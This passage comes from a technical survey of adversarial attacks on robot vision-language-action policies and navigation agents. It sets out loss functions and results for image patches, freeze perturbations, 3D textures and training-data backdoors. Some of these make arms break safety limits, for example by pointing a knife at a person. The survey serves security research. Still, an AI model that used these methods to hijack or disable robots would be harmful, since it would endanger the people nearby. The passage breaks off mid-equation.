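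The first term is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and correct movements. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The second term shrinks as the predicted movement gets further from the correct one. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so direction counts for more. If the correct movement is (0.3, 0, 0.4), its exact reverse has a loss of −0.6, a perpendicular movement of the same length has a loss of 0.28, and a movement twice as long in the correct direction has a loss of 1.2.

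The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) replaces the correct bin with one that the attacker chose, $t^i$, and makes it as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TMA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in I}\log p^i_{t^i}.$$

The target is the same for every image, so the attack aims to hold the chosen dimensions at fixed values for the whole episode.

### One dimension in numbers

If the correct value for dimension 1 is 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, the lower end of the range is 1.2 away and the upper end is 0.8 away, so UADA pulls the action towards −1. When the policy puts all its probability on the correct bin, the UADA loss is $(0.2+1)^2 = 1.44$.

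Now suppose the patch shifts 40% of the probability to −1. The average prediction becomes $0.6\times 0.2 + 0.4\times(-1) = -0.28$, and the loss drops to about 0.52. The robot still moves by 0.2, because the policy outputs the most probable bin. But the attacker can tell from the loss that the patch is improving and keep adjusting it until −1 becomes the most probable value.

UMA can reach a very low loss while barely changing the robot's movement. If the patch moves 99% of the probability into the next bin, the UMA loss falls from 0 to −4.6, but the movement changes only from 0.2 to 0.208. By the UADA loss, this patch is slightly worse than no patch. TMA has a similar problem, because with a target of 0, its loss is no lower for a prediction one bin away from the target than for one much farther away.

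To measure how far an attack shifts the action, Wang and colleagues introduced the normalised action discrepancy (NAD). It divides the actual error by the largest error possible in that dimension and averages over the attacked dimensions:

$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\hat a^i - a^i|}{\max\big(|a^i - a^i_{\min}|,\ |a^i - a^i_{\max}|\big)} .$$

In the example, the largest possible error is 1.2. A shift into the next bin gives an NAD of 0.7%, a prediction of −0.4 gives 50%, and −1 gives 100%. A targeted attack that achieves its target of 0 exactly gives only 17%, so a low NAD doesn't mean that a targeted attack failed. Wang and colleagues use NAD only for the untargeted attacks.

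### How the patches were made and tested

The patches cover 5% of the image. Wang and colleagues optimised them on recorded images and ran the policy in a closed loop only during testing.

The researchers made two sets of patches. For the first, they used simulated images from LIBERO-Long and a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on that suite. For the second, they used the general OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots in 24 environments. They call the second set "physical", but they tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator.

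The patches were tested on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one LIBERO suite. The attack is white-box only when a patch from the first set is used on the Long version. Otherwise, the patch has to transfer from the model it was made on to a closely related one.

Wang and colleagues tested each patch in the usual 500 trials per suite. They fixed the patch's position in each suite so that it covered neither the objects nor the arm, since a patch can also cause failures just by hiding them.

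### Failure rates near 100% in simulation

The table gives failure rates in percent for the patches made from simulated images. The TMA patch in the last row holds all three position dimensions at 0.

| Patch | Dimensions | NAD | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | – | – | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
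| UMA | 1 | 14.1 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| UMA | 1–3 | 11.4 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| UADA | 1 | 21.0 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| UADA | 1–3 | 17.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UPA | 1–3 | 14.5 | 96.2 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 |
| TMA | 1–3 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The optimised patches clearly have a far larger effect than random noise, which had a marked effect only on Spatial. The figures without a patch match those in *OpenVLA* to the decimal. That paper ran 1,500 trials per suite, and 500 trials cannot give a result of 15.3%, so Wang and colleagues probably reused this baseline without rerunning it. Reusing it hardly matters for failure rates near 100%.

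However, the failure rates are weak evidence of which objective is best. When UMA and UADA both attack dimension 1, UADA causes only one more failure in 2,000 trials. The UADA patch shifts the actions about 1.5 times as far, with an NAD of 21.0% compared with 14.1%, but the robot already fails nearly every time under UMA, so a stronger attack can barely raise the failure rate.

UPA is the only attack in the table that stays well below the maximum failure rate, and it does worse than the baseline it was meant to improve on. It has a higher NAD than UMA on the same three dimensions but causes fewer failures, so a larger shift in the action does not always make failure more likely. In a separate tuning experiment with the same weights, Wang and colleagues report a mean failure rate of 93.4% for UPA, nearly four points above the main result, so gaps of a few points between objectives may mean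 little.

The gripper's path differs more between attacks than the failure rate does. Under UADA the gripper strays much further from its normal path than under UMA, and under UPA it moves chaotically and sometimes leaves the camera's view. These differences would matter to a person standing next to the robot, but all of these trials count equally toward the failure rate.

### Patches made from real-world images

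The attack was harder for the patches made from BridgeData V2, because both the model and the images differed from those in the tests. These patches were weaker overall, and their failure rates differed by objective. On Object, UMA on dimension 1 made the robot fail in 60.8% of trials and UADA in 98.8%. On Goal, the rates were 64.8% and 92.6%. UADA on all three position dimensions still caused failure in 100% of trials on every suite.

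UPA averaged 70.7%. It did about as well as UMA on the same dimensions on Object (57.0% against 56.4%) but much worse on Goal (57.2% against 80.0%). A patch therefore seems to transfer better when it pulls the prediction towards the far end of the range, as UADA does, but not when it reverses the direction of movement, as UPA does. Wang and colleagues could not have seen UADA's advantage from the first set of patches alone.

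Some of the patches resemble the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA learned from too few kinds of robots and camera angles, so it responds to these patterns as if they were part of the arm.

### The real arm and other policies

Wang and colleagues also ran 100 trials with a UADA patch on a real arm, a UR10e with a two-finger gripper and a fixed webcam. The tasks were to put a carrot or a corn cob on a plate, put a carrot in a bowl, and turn a pot upright. They report an "attack success rate" of just over 43%, which is again a task failure rate.

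Wang and colleagues add in their supplement that they counted only tasks the robot had completed without the patch. This removes the most obvious source of ordinary failures, though a robot that succeeds once may still fail on the next attempt. They give no result for a random-noise patch on the real arm, so it is hard to tell how many failures the optimised pattern caused. With 100 trials, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way.

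The patches were much less effective on policies less closely related to OpenVLA. The supplement includes a test on LLaRA, a different VLA, in a simulated benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The most effective patch at each level raised the failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points.

For *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues reran three of the attacks on LIBERO. On OpenVLA, the failure rates were nearly the same as before, at 100% for UADA, 94.2% for UPA and 100% for TMA. On SpatialVLA, they were 39.5%, 43.6% and 54.7%, respectively. Only TMA runs on $\pi_0$-FAST, where it reached 24.8% in simulation and 42.5% on a real arm.

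Li and colleagues calculated these rates as 100% minus the success rate, without subtracting a baseline failure rate. When discussing another attack, they warn that such failures may come from the model itself. Other results in *AttackVLA* suggest that many did. They also trained versions of the same models with a hidden trigger and tested them without showing it. In simulation, SpatialVLA failed in 39% to 43% of these trials on average, and $\pi_0$-FAST in 22% to 25%. On the real arm, $\pi_0$-FAST failed in 40% of trials.

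These retrained models are only rough substitutes for the originals, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* gives a lower baseline of 14.5% for $\pi_0$-FAST. Still, the comparison suggests that UADA and UPA had little or no effect on SpatialVLA, and that the same may be true of TMA on $\pi_0$-FAST.

### What the targeted attack achieved

In their main test of TMA, Wang and colleagues set the target to 0 and attacked one dimension at a time. The table gives the mean failure rate over the four suites, in percent.

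| Dimension held at 0 | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real-world images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (movement along x) | 99.5 | 68.7 |
| 2 (movement along y) | 99.8 | 84.2 |
| 3 (movement along z) | 99.3 | 51.0 |
| 4 (rotation about x) | 67.6 | 58.6 |
| 5 (rotation about y) | 98.2 | 68.8 |
| 6 (rotation about z) | 93.2 | 51.2 |
| 7 (gripper) | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| 1–3 together | 100 | 86.6 |

Dimension 4 stands out in the first column. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks do not depend on this rotation. In one trial, the patch targeted dimension 4, but the robot still picked up a black bowl from a small dish and put it down elsewhere, as instructed.

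But this explanation does not account for the rest of the results. According to the supplement, the bowl task requires no change in any of the three rotations, so holding dimension 5 or 6 at 0 should be just as harmless. Yet on Spatial, the suite containing this task, those two attacks made the robot fail in every trial, and the attack on dimension 4 made it fail in 94%. Many of these failures probably had other causes. OpenVLA predicts all seven numbers from the same image, one after another, so a patch that forces one to a set value can easily change the others. Also, if Wang and colleagues set their targets on the scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0 may have meant a slow, steady rotation.

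The gripper results also depend on the task. Holding dimension 7 at 0 with the first kind of patch caused failure in 99.2% of trials on Spatial but 67.2% on Goal, which includes tasks such as turning on a stove. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop on Goal with a different attack that forces the gripper open, and they note that some Goal tasks do not require the robot to release anything.

A smaller experiment in the supplement measured how close the policy came to the target. Wang and colleagues attacked dimension 1 with four other targets, using patches made from simulated images:

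| Target value | Mean distance from the target | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 82.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.049 | 87.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.132 | 78.4% |
| −1.0 | 0.107 | 74.2% |

If the distances are on the same scale as the targets, the predictions were fairly accurate, off by about 6 to 17 bins on average, and Wang and colleagues found that larger patches reduced the error further. The failure rates, however, are inconsistent with such close control over a whole episode. An arm that moves along the x-axis at nearly full speed at every step should almost never complete a task, but with a target of 1.0 the robot still completed 21.6% of them. The patch probably lost much of its effect in those trials, perhaps because the robot reached positions that the recorded images did not cover.

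Plots of the gripper's path are the best evidence of control in the closed loop. When the patch held dimension 1 at 0, the gripper moved less along the x-axis, as intended. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the policy output the target value during the trials.

TMA therefore has a targeted objective, but its main results are failure rates. A patch that only confused the policy could score 100% on this measure without ever producing the chosen command. Li and colleagues also score TMA by failed tasks, as they do UADA and UPA. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to redirect a robot to a whole task, and they list this work among the untargeted attacks.

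Puthumanaillam and colleagues point out that even lasting control of this kind would fall well short of redirecting the task. A patch that held dimension 7 at one value throughout would keep the gripper either open or closed, so the robot could not pick up an object and put it down somewhere else.

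## Making a robot freeze or break safety limits

An attacker may want a robot to stop moving or to break a physical safety limit, for instance by bringing a knife too close to a person. These goals are more specific than making the robot fail its task, but they don't require it to complete a different one. Stopping is an action-level target. Breaking a limit is a separate kind of goal, which specifies the harm but not the actions that lead to it. Failure rates and target completion rates don't measure either goal properly, because a robot can fail without freezing and can break a limit while doing what the user asked.

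### One image for many instructions

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes small changes to whole camera images so that a VLA stops acting. The attacker has the VLA's parameters and can alter its images but doesn't know what instruction the user will give, so the altered image has to work for instructions the attacker has never seen.

The attack relies on a token that means no further movement. In SpatialVLA this token ends a sequence of actions, and for OpenVLA the researchers use a "do nothing" token. The third model they attacked was probably $\pi_0$-FAST, which outputs tokens. They call it $\pi_0$ and report that it also signals the end of its actions with a token, but $\pi_0$ has a flow-matching decoder, which refines a chunk of numbers and never outputs an end token. *AttackVLA* lists the same results under $\pi_0$-FAST.

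For a single known instruction, ordinary projected gradient descent towards the freeze token would do. To cover unknown instructions, the attacker starts with 20 reference instructions and alternates between two steps. The inner step makes the instructions harder to defeat. In each one, it uses gradients to find the word that most affects freezing, replaces that word with a synonym and keeps the change if freezing becomes less likely. After ten rounds of this, the outer step adjusts the image so that freezing becomes more likely under all 20 reworded instructions together. With $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $\mathrm{Syn}(p_i)$ for the possible rewordings of instruction $p_i$, the problem is

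$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{20}\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Syn}(p_i)} \big[-\log P(\text{freeze}\mid x', p)\big].$$

Suppose the current image makes the policy freeze with probability 0.9 when the instruction mentions a "scale", but only 0.5 when it mentions a "weighing machine". The loss is 0.11 for the first wording and 0.69 for the second. The inner step selects the second, so the next change to the image is meant to strengthen the attack on the wording where it is weakest.

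The rewordings soon stop making sense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" eventually became "put the bowl on the see cable car". This doesn't matter to the attacker, who only needs wordings that make the robot harder to freeze.

The procedure is slow because it repeats both steps 100 times, for a total of 20,000 attempted word swaps and 2,000 image gradients per picture. An attacker would have to prepare the image in advance, which is easier if the robot is standing still than if it is moving.

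### What the freeze rates count

Wang, Li and colleagues tested images from the four LIBERO suites, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. They drew the reference instructions for some attacks at random from other datasets, and had OpenAI's o3 model write the instructions for others after seeing the image. The table gives the percentage of images that froze each model, averaged over the suites.

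| Perturbation | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Optimised for one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 random instructions | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 instructions from o3 | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| 20 random instructions, with rewording | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| 20 instructions from o3, with rewording | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more instructions. On OpenVLA, going from one instruction to 20 raised the rate from 17% to 92% without any rewording. The inner step added 16 points on SpatialVLA and 29 on $\pi_0$ when the instructions were random, but only 3 and 11 when o3 had written them, so rewording seems to be partly a substitute for variety. Some of o3's instructions were also similar to those used in the test. One was about putting a juice carton into a basket, and one LIBERO task is to put orange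 juice in the basket.

The attack's success also depends on the size of the perturbation. On SpatialVLA, it almost never worked with a limit of 1/255, but it worked on more than 95% of images at 8/255 and above.

These are percentages of images, so they don't directly measure how often a robot would stay frozen for a whole episode. There is good reason to think it would, because a frozen robot keeps seeing the same scene, unlike one that an attack sets in motion, so one perturbation can keep working. But people and objects around the robot may still move, and if the attack fails even once, the robot can move and change its own view. Wang, Li and colleagues worked only in simulation and name real-world tests as future work.

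### When a stopped robot is safe

Stopping is a basic protection in robot safety rules. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, describes four ways of sharing a workspace. In one, sensors stop the robot as soon as a person enters its area, and it resumes only after the person has left. ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications.

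A stop is only safe under certain conditions, however. ISO 10218-2 has separate sections on holding position, loss of power and protection from unexpected start-up. Freezing a policy with an image provides none of these protections. The robot may start moving again as soon as the image changes, perhaps just as someone reaches in to see what is wrong.

The harm from a freeze also depends on what the robot was doing. Freezing is probably harmless for an arm with an empty gripper above a table, but dangerous for one holding a pan over a lit burner. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks on availability, warns that a stalled robot can collide with something or drop its load. Wang, Li and colleagues mention interrupted surgery and vehicles that stop suddenly in traffic. They add that a frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task, so a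 supervisor may take a while to notice. Liu and colleagues say that automatic monitors may also react late, detecting danger only after the robot has become unavailable.

Attackers can also exploit a robot's intended stopping behaviour. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attack that plays short warnings, such as "stop immediately", into a robot's audio channel. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, this brought robots to a hard stop in up to 98.3% of cases. The language model interprets the warning correctly, and stopping would be the right response if the danger were real. Filtering out such words would defeat the attack, but it would also make the robot ignore genuine warnings.

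A robot may also do damage before it stops. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) places obstacles where they block an arm's possible movements. The VLAs tested often slowed down near an obstacle, drifted into it and then got stuck. Someone who only checked whether the robot had stopped would miss the collision.

### Safety limits as the attacker's goal

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, count an attack as successful only if the robot breaks a physical limit. They object to studies that treat every malfunction as a safety problem, because a failed task or a stalled robot may endanger nobody. From ISO/TS 15066 they derive three conditions that a safe robot must meet:

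$$\|x^{\mathrm{ee}}_t - x^{\mathrm{human}}_t\|_2 > T_{\mathrm{critical}}, \qquad \dot x^{\mathrm{ee}}_t \le T^{\mathrm{ee}} \ \text{and}\ \dot x^{\mathrm{env}}_t \le T^{\mathrm{env}}, \qquad O_{\mathrm{contact}} \cap O_{\mathrm{forbidden}} = \emptyset .$$

The first keeps the end of the arm ($x^{\mathrm{ee}}$) at a minimum distance from people, the second limits the speed of the arm and of objects, and the third forbids contact with certain objects. Each has its own category of violation:

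- **Critical:** the robot is using a hazardous tool, such as a knife or a welding torch, and comes too close to a space that people can reach.
- **Dangerous:** the robot is working near a person and moves too fast or lets go of an object too early, for example while handing over hot tea.
- **Risky:** no person is nearby, but the robot hits a wall, a machine or an object that has nothing to do with its task.

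These categories apply the standard rather loosely. ISO limits the ISO 10218 series to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, whereas the test scenes in *ANNIE* include cutting an apple, pouring wine and fetching coffee. A violation in these tests means the robot crossed the researchers' threshold, which may not be the point at which it would injure someone.

### How the attack picks a direction and a moment

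The policy only knows how to cut the apple, so Huang, Wang and colleagues train a second network, the "attack leader", to work out which motor commands would bring the knife closer to a person. The network receives two camera views and the category of violation, and it outputs a direction $d_t$ and a strength $c_t$. The direction has four entries, three for position and one for the gripper, and each is −1, 0 or 1. The target for the current image is the policy's normal action plus this push:

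$$\tilde a_t = a_t + c_t\, d_t .$$

Projected gradient descent then alters the image so that the policy's output moves towards $\tilde a_t$. Suppose the arm would normally move 1 cm towards the apple and the person is on its left. A push of 0.5 cm to the left at every step would bring the knife 10 cm closer to the person after 20 steps, and no single movement would look abrupt. The network computes a new push for each image, so the push can change if the person moves.

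Choosing when to attack also helps. The required push is usually large early in a movement and small towards the end, so an adaptive version of the attack perturbs many of the early images and skips most of the later ones. In one scenario, it changed about one image in three and broke the limit every time, as did the version that changed every image.

The researchers assume that the attacker can change images inside a compromised camera, in the robot's memory or on the way to a cloud server. They trained a separate leader for each scenario on about 240 recorded sequences and found that the leaders struggled with tasks they hadn't been trained on.

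### Broken limits and failed tasks

Huang, Wang and colleagues attacked two policies, Baku and ACT, running 20 test sequences per scenario and perturbing every image. They call both policies VLAs, but the policies have only 10 to 100 million parameters and are not built on a vision-language model. In the table, "limit broken" is the percentage of attacked runs with a violation. "Successes lost" is the relative drop in task success, so 100 means the robot never completed the task under attack.

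| Category | Task | Baku: limit broken | Baku: successes lost | ACT: limit broken | ACT: successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut apple with knife | 70 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Critical | Open canned food | 80 | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Critical | Open box with scissors | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous | Place cup on plate | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Dangerous | Put fork near plate | 100 | 100 | 50 | 65 |
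| Dangerous | Put apple on plate | 70 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Risky | Put sponge in sink | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky | Pour wine into cup | 30 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Risky | Take coffee | 50 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

When Baku put the apple on the plate under attack, it broke a safety limit in 70% of runs, but its successes fell by only 20%. If it had always succeeded without an attack, it would have succeeded in 80% of the attacked runs, so at least half of the attacked runs must have both completed the task and broken a limit. In such a run, the arm may have swung the apple past someone too fast before putting it on the plate as the user asked. Measuring only the failure rate would count this as a normal success.

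The opposite happened with ACT on the task of placing a cup on a plate. Under attack, it failed every run but broke the limit being tested in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it failed in other ways, such as never getting the cup to the plate.

In *ANNIE*'s detailed results, the robots broke safety limits in 72% of runs in the critical scenarios, 52% in the dangerous ones and 50% in the risky ones, averaged over both policies. The paper's introduction instead gives 52%, 67% and 50%.

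A separate comparison suggests that much of the effect comes from the leader's directions. Pushing the action in random directions broke the limit in 10% of runs, compared with 30% for pushing it in one fixed direction towards the person and 50% for following the leader. The researchers also tried a transfer attack on ACT, using a substitute model they had trained themselves. The attack succeeded in 10% of runs, so it may have done no better than random pushes.

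For the physical test, the researchers trained ACT on real data and had it control a UR3 arm holding a knife, instructed to cut an apple. In four of ten trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. However, the researchers had applied the attack to recorded sequences and then replayed the resulting movements on the robot. The test shows that a real arm can carry out these movements, but not that the attack keeps working when the policy sees the results of its own actions. With only ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

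### Unsafe runs without an attack

Robots also break safety limits when nobody attacks them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed ordinary LIBERO tasks and checked each run against up to eight kinds of limit. A run counts as unsafe if, for instance, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, or if the robot moves an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm or tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tasks, but each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of its runs.

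Policies that succeeded more often were not always safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA but broke a safety limit in 28.0% of runs, compared with 22.6% for OpenVLA. In a second benchmark, set in simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe.

A violation rate under attack therefore needs a baseline, just as a failure rate does. *SABER* divides the average number of violations per episode under attack by the average without an attack.

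Counting violations also ignores how serious they are. With a limit of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both count as one violation. Fan and colleagues add a severity score, which for a contact force $F$ in newtons is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ F-200)}{200}\right).$$

This gives 0.005 for the first contact and 1 for the second. The 200-newton limit stands in for values in ISO/TS 15066, and Fan and colleagues stress that it should not be used to certify a real robot.

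Adding objects to a scene can make a robot behave dangerously, without tampering with the camera images. *RedVLA* (2026) placed a knife on the object that real robot arms had to pick up, or cups in the arms' path. The arms ran $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, which completed more than 90% of the same tasks in the original scenes. With the added objects, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

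### Published attacks under one protocol

For *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues ran six adversarial attacks on LIBERO. They scored the three patch attacks by Wang and colleagues by failed tasks, including TMA, even though it has a fixed target action. They scored the other three, plain projected gradient descent, FreezeVLA and an attack on the instruction called RoboGCG, by how often the arm stayed still for the whole trial. They did not score any of the six on whether it made the robot carry out a longer sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. In November 2025, before several attempts at task redirection, Li and colleagues concluded that existing attacks caused only general failure or a static robot.

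Li and colleagues' choice of measures contributes to this result. They describe RoboGCG as a way to cause specific wrong behaviours, but they tested only whether it stopped the arm. It did so in 79% of trials on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and none on $\pi_0$-FAST. They also tested TabVLA, an attack that forces the gripper open, and scored it as a static attack too. In one real-world trial they illustrate, TabVLA made the arm drop a piece of fried chicken halfway.

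The comparison does not independently confirm FreezeVLA's results. All 24 figures for FreezeVLA and projected gradient descent across the models and suites are the same as in the original paper, and two researchers worked on both studies. However, *FreezeVLA* reports these figures as the percentage of images that cause freezing, whereas *AttackVLA* presents them as the percentage of trials in which the arm never moved. Li and colleagues tested three other attacks on a real arm, but not FreezeVLA.

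In a backdoor attack such as TabVLA, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the policy learns to react to a trigger. Li and colleagues built their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, to make a robot carry out a whole chosen sequence of actions. With 4% of the training data altered, it succeeded in 58.4% of simulated trials and 50% of trials on a real arm. A backdoored policy learns the attacker's sequence during training, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to cause the behaviour in a policy whose training the attacker did not tamper with.

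## Adversarial textures and objects placed in the scene

Most of the VLA attacks described so far add a pattern to the camera image, where it keeps its position, size and shape for the whole episode. A pattern on a real surface, however, appears to turn as the camera or the object moves and to grow as the camera approaches, and other things hide parts of it. If the pattern covers an object that the robot handles, the gripper hides some of it during the grasp.

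Some geometry shows how large these changes are. The area that a small flat patch takes up in the image is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\cos\varphi}{r^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance to the camera and $\varphi$ is the viewing angle, with 0° meaning a view from straight in front. At 60° the patch covers half the area it would cover from the front, and at 80° only 17%. When a camera on the robot's wrist moves from 80 cm to 25 cm away, the area grows about tenfold. For this reason, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, put the pattern on a solid object, which has some surface facing the camera from most directions. Distance also determines which details the camera can make out, so they optimise the pattern for distant views first, where only broad areas of colour are visible, and then for close ones.

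### How gradients reach a surface

To improve a texture, a white-box attacker needs the policy's gradient for each pixel and also has to know which part of the texture that pixel shows. A differentiable renderer provides this link, because it draws a 3D object and also computes how each pixel depends on the surface colours. Robot simulators usually can't do this, so attackers often draw only the patterned object with a differentiable renderer and insert it into the simulator's image:

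$$o(T) = M \odot R(T) + (1-M)\odot o_{\mathrm{sim}} .$$

Here $T$ is the texture, $R(T)$ the drawing of the object, and $M$ a mask that is 1 where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere. For a loss $L$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial T}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(M\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}\Big).$$

If making a pixel brighter would help the attack, and that pixel shows a spot on the side of a mug, the attacker brightens that spot. A spot hidden behind the gripper gets no gradient from that image, but it may be visible in another image and need to be darker, so the attacker averages the gradients over many views. The attacker needs to know the object's shape and position, the camera's position and the lighting, as well as the policy's parameters.

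### Navigation agents: lost or led elsewhere

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) surveys attacks on agents that find their way through buildings. Two of the physical attacks it lists have different goals.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) put a partly transparent patch on the object an agent was looking for, so that the agent's object detector would miss it. In simulated homes, this lowered the agent's success rate from 94.85% to 72.46%, averaged over six kinds of object. The attacker made the agent fail to find its goal but did not choose where it went.

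The agent sometimes found objects that the detector usually missed. A patch on a television raised the detector's miss rate from 19% to 98% of test views, but the agent still found the television in 60% of episodes. A few detections over a long search may be enough for the agent to find an object. The navigation simulator also drew the patch differently from the renderer used to optimise it.

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker does choose a destination. The agent, called HAMT, follows written directions through 3D scans of real buildings. The attacker recolours a piece of furniture on its way and has the agent's parameters and a 3D model of the building, but doesn't know the user's instruction. From the furniture, the attacker plans a route $\hat v_0, \hat v_1, \dots$ to a place at least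 3 m from the user's destination, and then minimises

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi\big(\hat v_t \mid \ell,\ \text{places and views so far}\big),$$

averaged over recorded instructions $\ell$ that lead past the furniture. This makes every step of the attacker's route more likely, including steps after the furniture is out of sight.

In 273 tests with new instructions, the agent ended up within 3 m of the attacker's destination 21.61% of the time, compared with 3.66% when the furniture was unaltered. It followed the user's instruction successfully in 53.85% of the tests, down from 82.42%. In more than half of its failures under attack, the agent ended up somewhere other than the attacker's destination.

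Making the agent stop at the furniture requires only one wrong decision, and the agent stopped there in 75.98% of tests with the attack and 0.98% without it. Making it stop at the end of a route the attacker chose was harder. On a second dataset with longer routes, the agent passed the attacker's destination in 78.74% of tests (35.43% without the attack) but stopped there in only 20.47%. Yang, Shi and colleagues suspect the agent had learned to expect longer routes.

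They also found that they had to optimise the texture for more than one view. In a smaller experiment, the agent reached the chosen destination in 19.05% of tests when they drew the furniture from three successive points on the route during optimisation, compared with 4.08% when they drew it from only one.

These results show task redirection, though in an easier setting than manipulation. The agent jumps between fixed points on a map, so small errors don't accumulate, and the researchers moved it along the correct route until it reached the furniture. They did not test a random texture, so the furniture's strange look alone might explain some of the agent's failures. It is less likely to explain why the agent reached a chosen place. Neither navigation attack was tried on a real robot.

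### Tex3D: recolouring the objects a robot handles

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies white-box texture attacks to VLAs in LIBERO. The simulator draws the robot and the table, while a differentiable renderer draws the recoloured object, matching its position and lighting to the simulator's. On OpenVLA, the attack caused an average failure rate of 88.1%, which fell to 65.8% without position matching and to 76.8% without lighting matching.

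The attack sets colours only at the corners of the triangles that make up the object's surface and blends them in between, which keeps the pattern smooth. It also gives more weight to moments when the view changes quickly. In one example, the grasp had a weight of 0.90, and the beginning and end of the task had a weight of 0.20. Weighting all moments equally lowered the robot's failure rate to 82.1%.

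The untargeted version maximises the distance between the policy's actions and its normal ones. The targeted version minimises the distance between the policy's actions and a sequence of actions that would move the gripper towards a different target. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The last column shows how far the policy's actions were from the target actions in the targeted version.

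| Policy | No attack | Random texture | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance from target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 0.0176 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 0.0237 |
| $\pi_0$ | 4.6 | 10.7 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 0.0305 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.8 | 7.4 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 0.0372 |

In the control tests, random noise and four plain colours each had only a small effect, and using two renderers instead of one changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The optimised pattern must therefore cause most of the failures.

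The evidence that the attack controls the robot is weaker. The small distances suggest that the policy closely followed the attacker's sequence. But as with Wang and colleagues' targeted patch, the robot still completed many of the user's tasks (28.8% with $\pi_{0.5}$), so the attacker probably did not control it for whole episodes. Neither measure shows how often the gripper reached the other target, so the results establish that the attack causes failures, but not that it redirects the robot to another task.

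Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared their textures with the flat patch by Wang and colleagues. In simulation, the patch's failure rate fell from 100% to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when objects were rotated, while the textures' rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1%. On a real Franka arm with 3D-printed objects, the textures caused failure in about 67% of trials. The flat patch caused failure in 41% to 51%, or 50% to 57% when it was optimised over random views. These rates include any failures that would have happened without an attack, but they are still useful for comparing the two kinds of attack.

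### UniTexture: one texture for ten tasks

Tex3D needs a new texture for each task, but *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimises a single texture for a plate or a bowl across all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. The method first adjusts the renderer's lighting and materials until the rendered object matches the simulator's image, then changes only the texture, using the policy's gradients.

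The target is one motor command, a full movement upwards at every step. For OpenVLA, the loss makes the bin for that command more likely, as in Wang and colleagues' targeted attack. The $\pi_{0.5}$ model uses flow matching, so the researchers take a demonstrated chunk of $H$ actions and replace its vertical movements with the target. They then push the network towards this altered chunk $A^*$. With $A^{*\tau}$ for the blend of $A^*$ and noise $\epsilon$, the loss is

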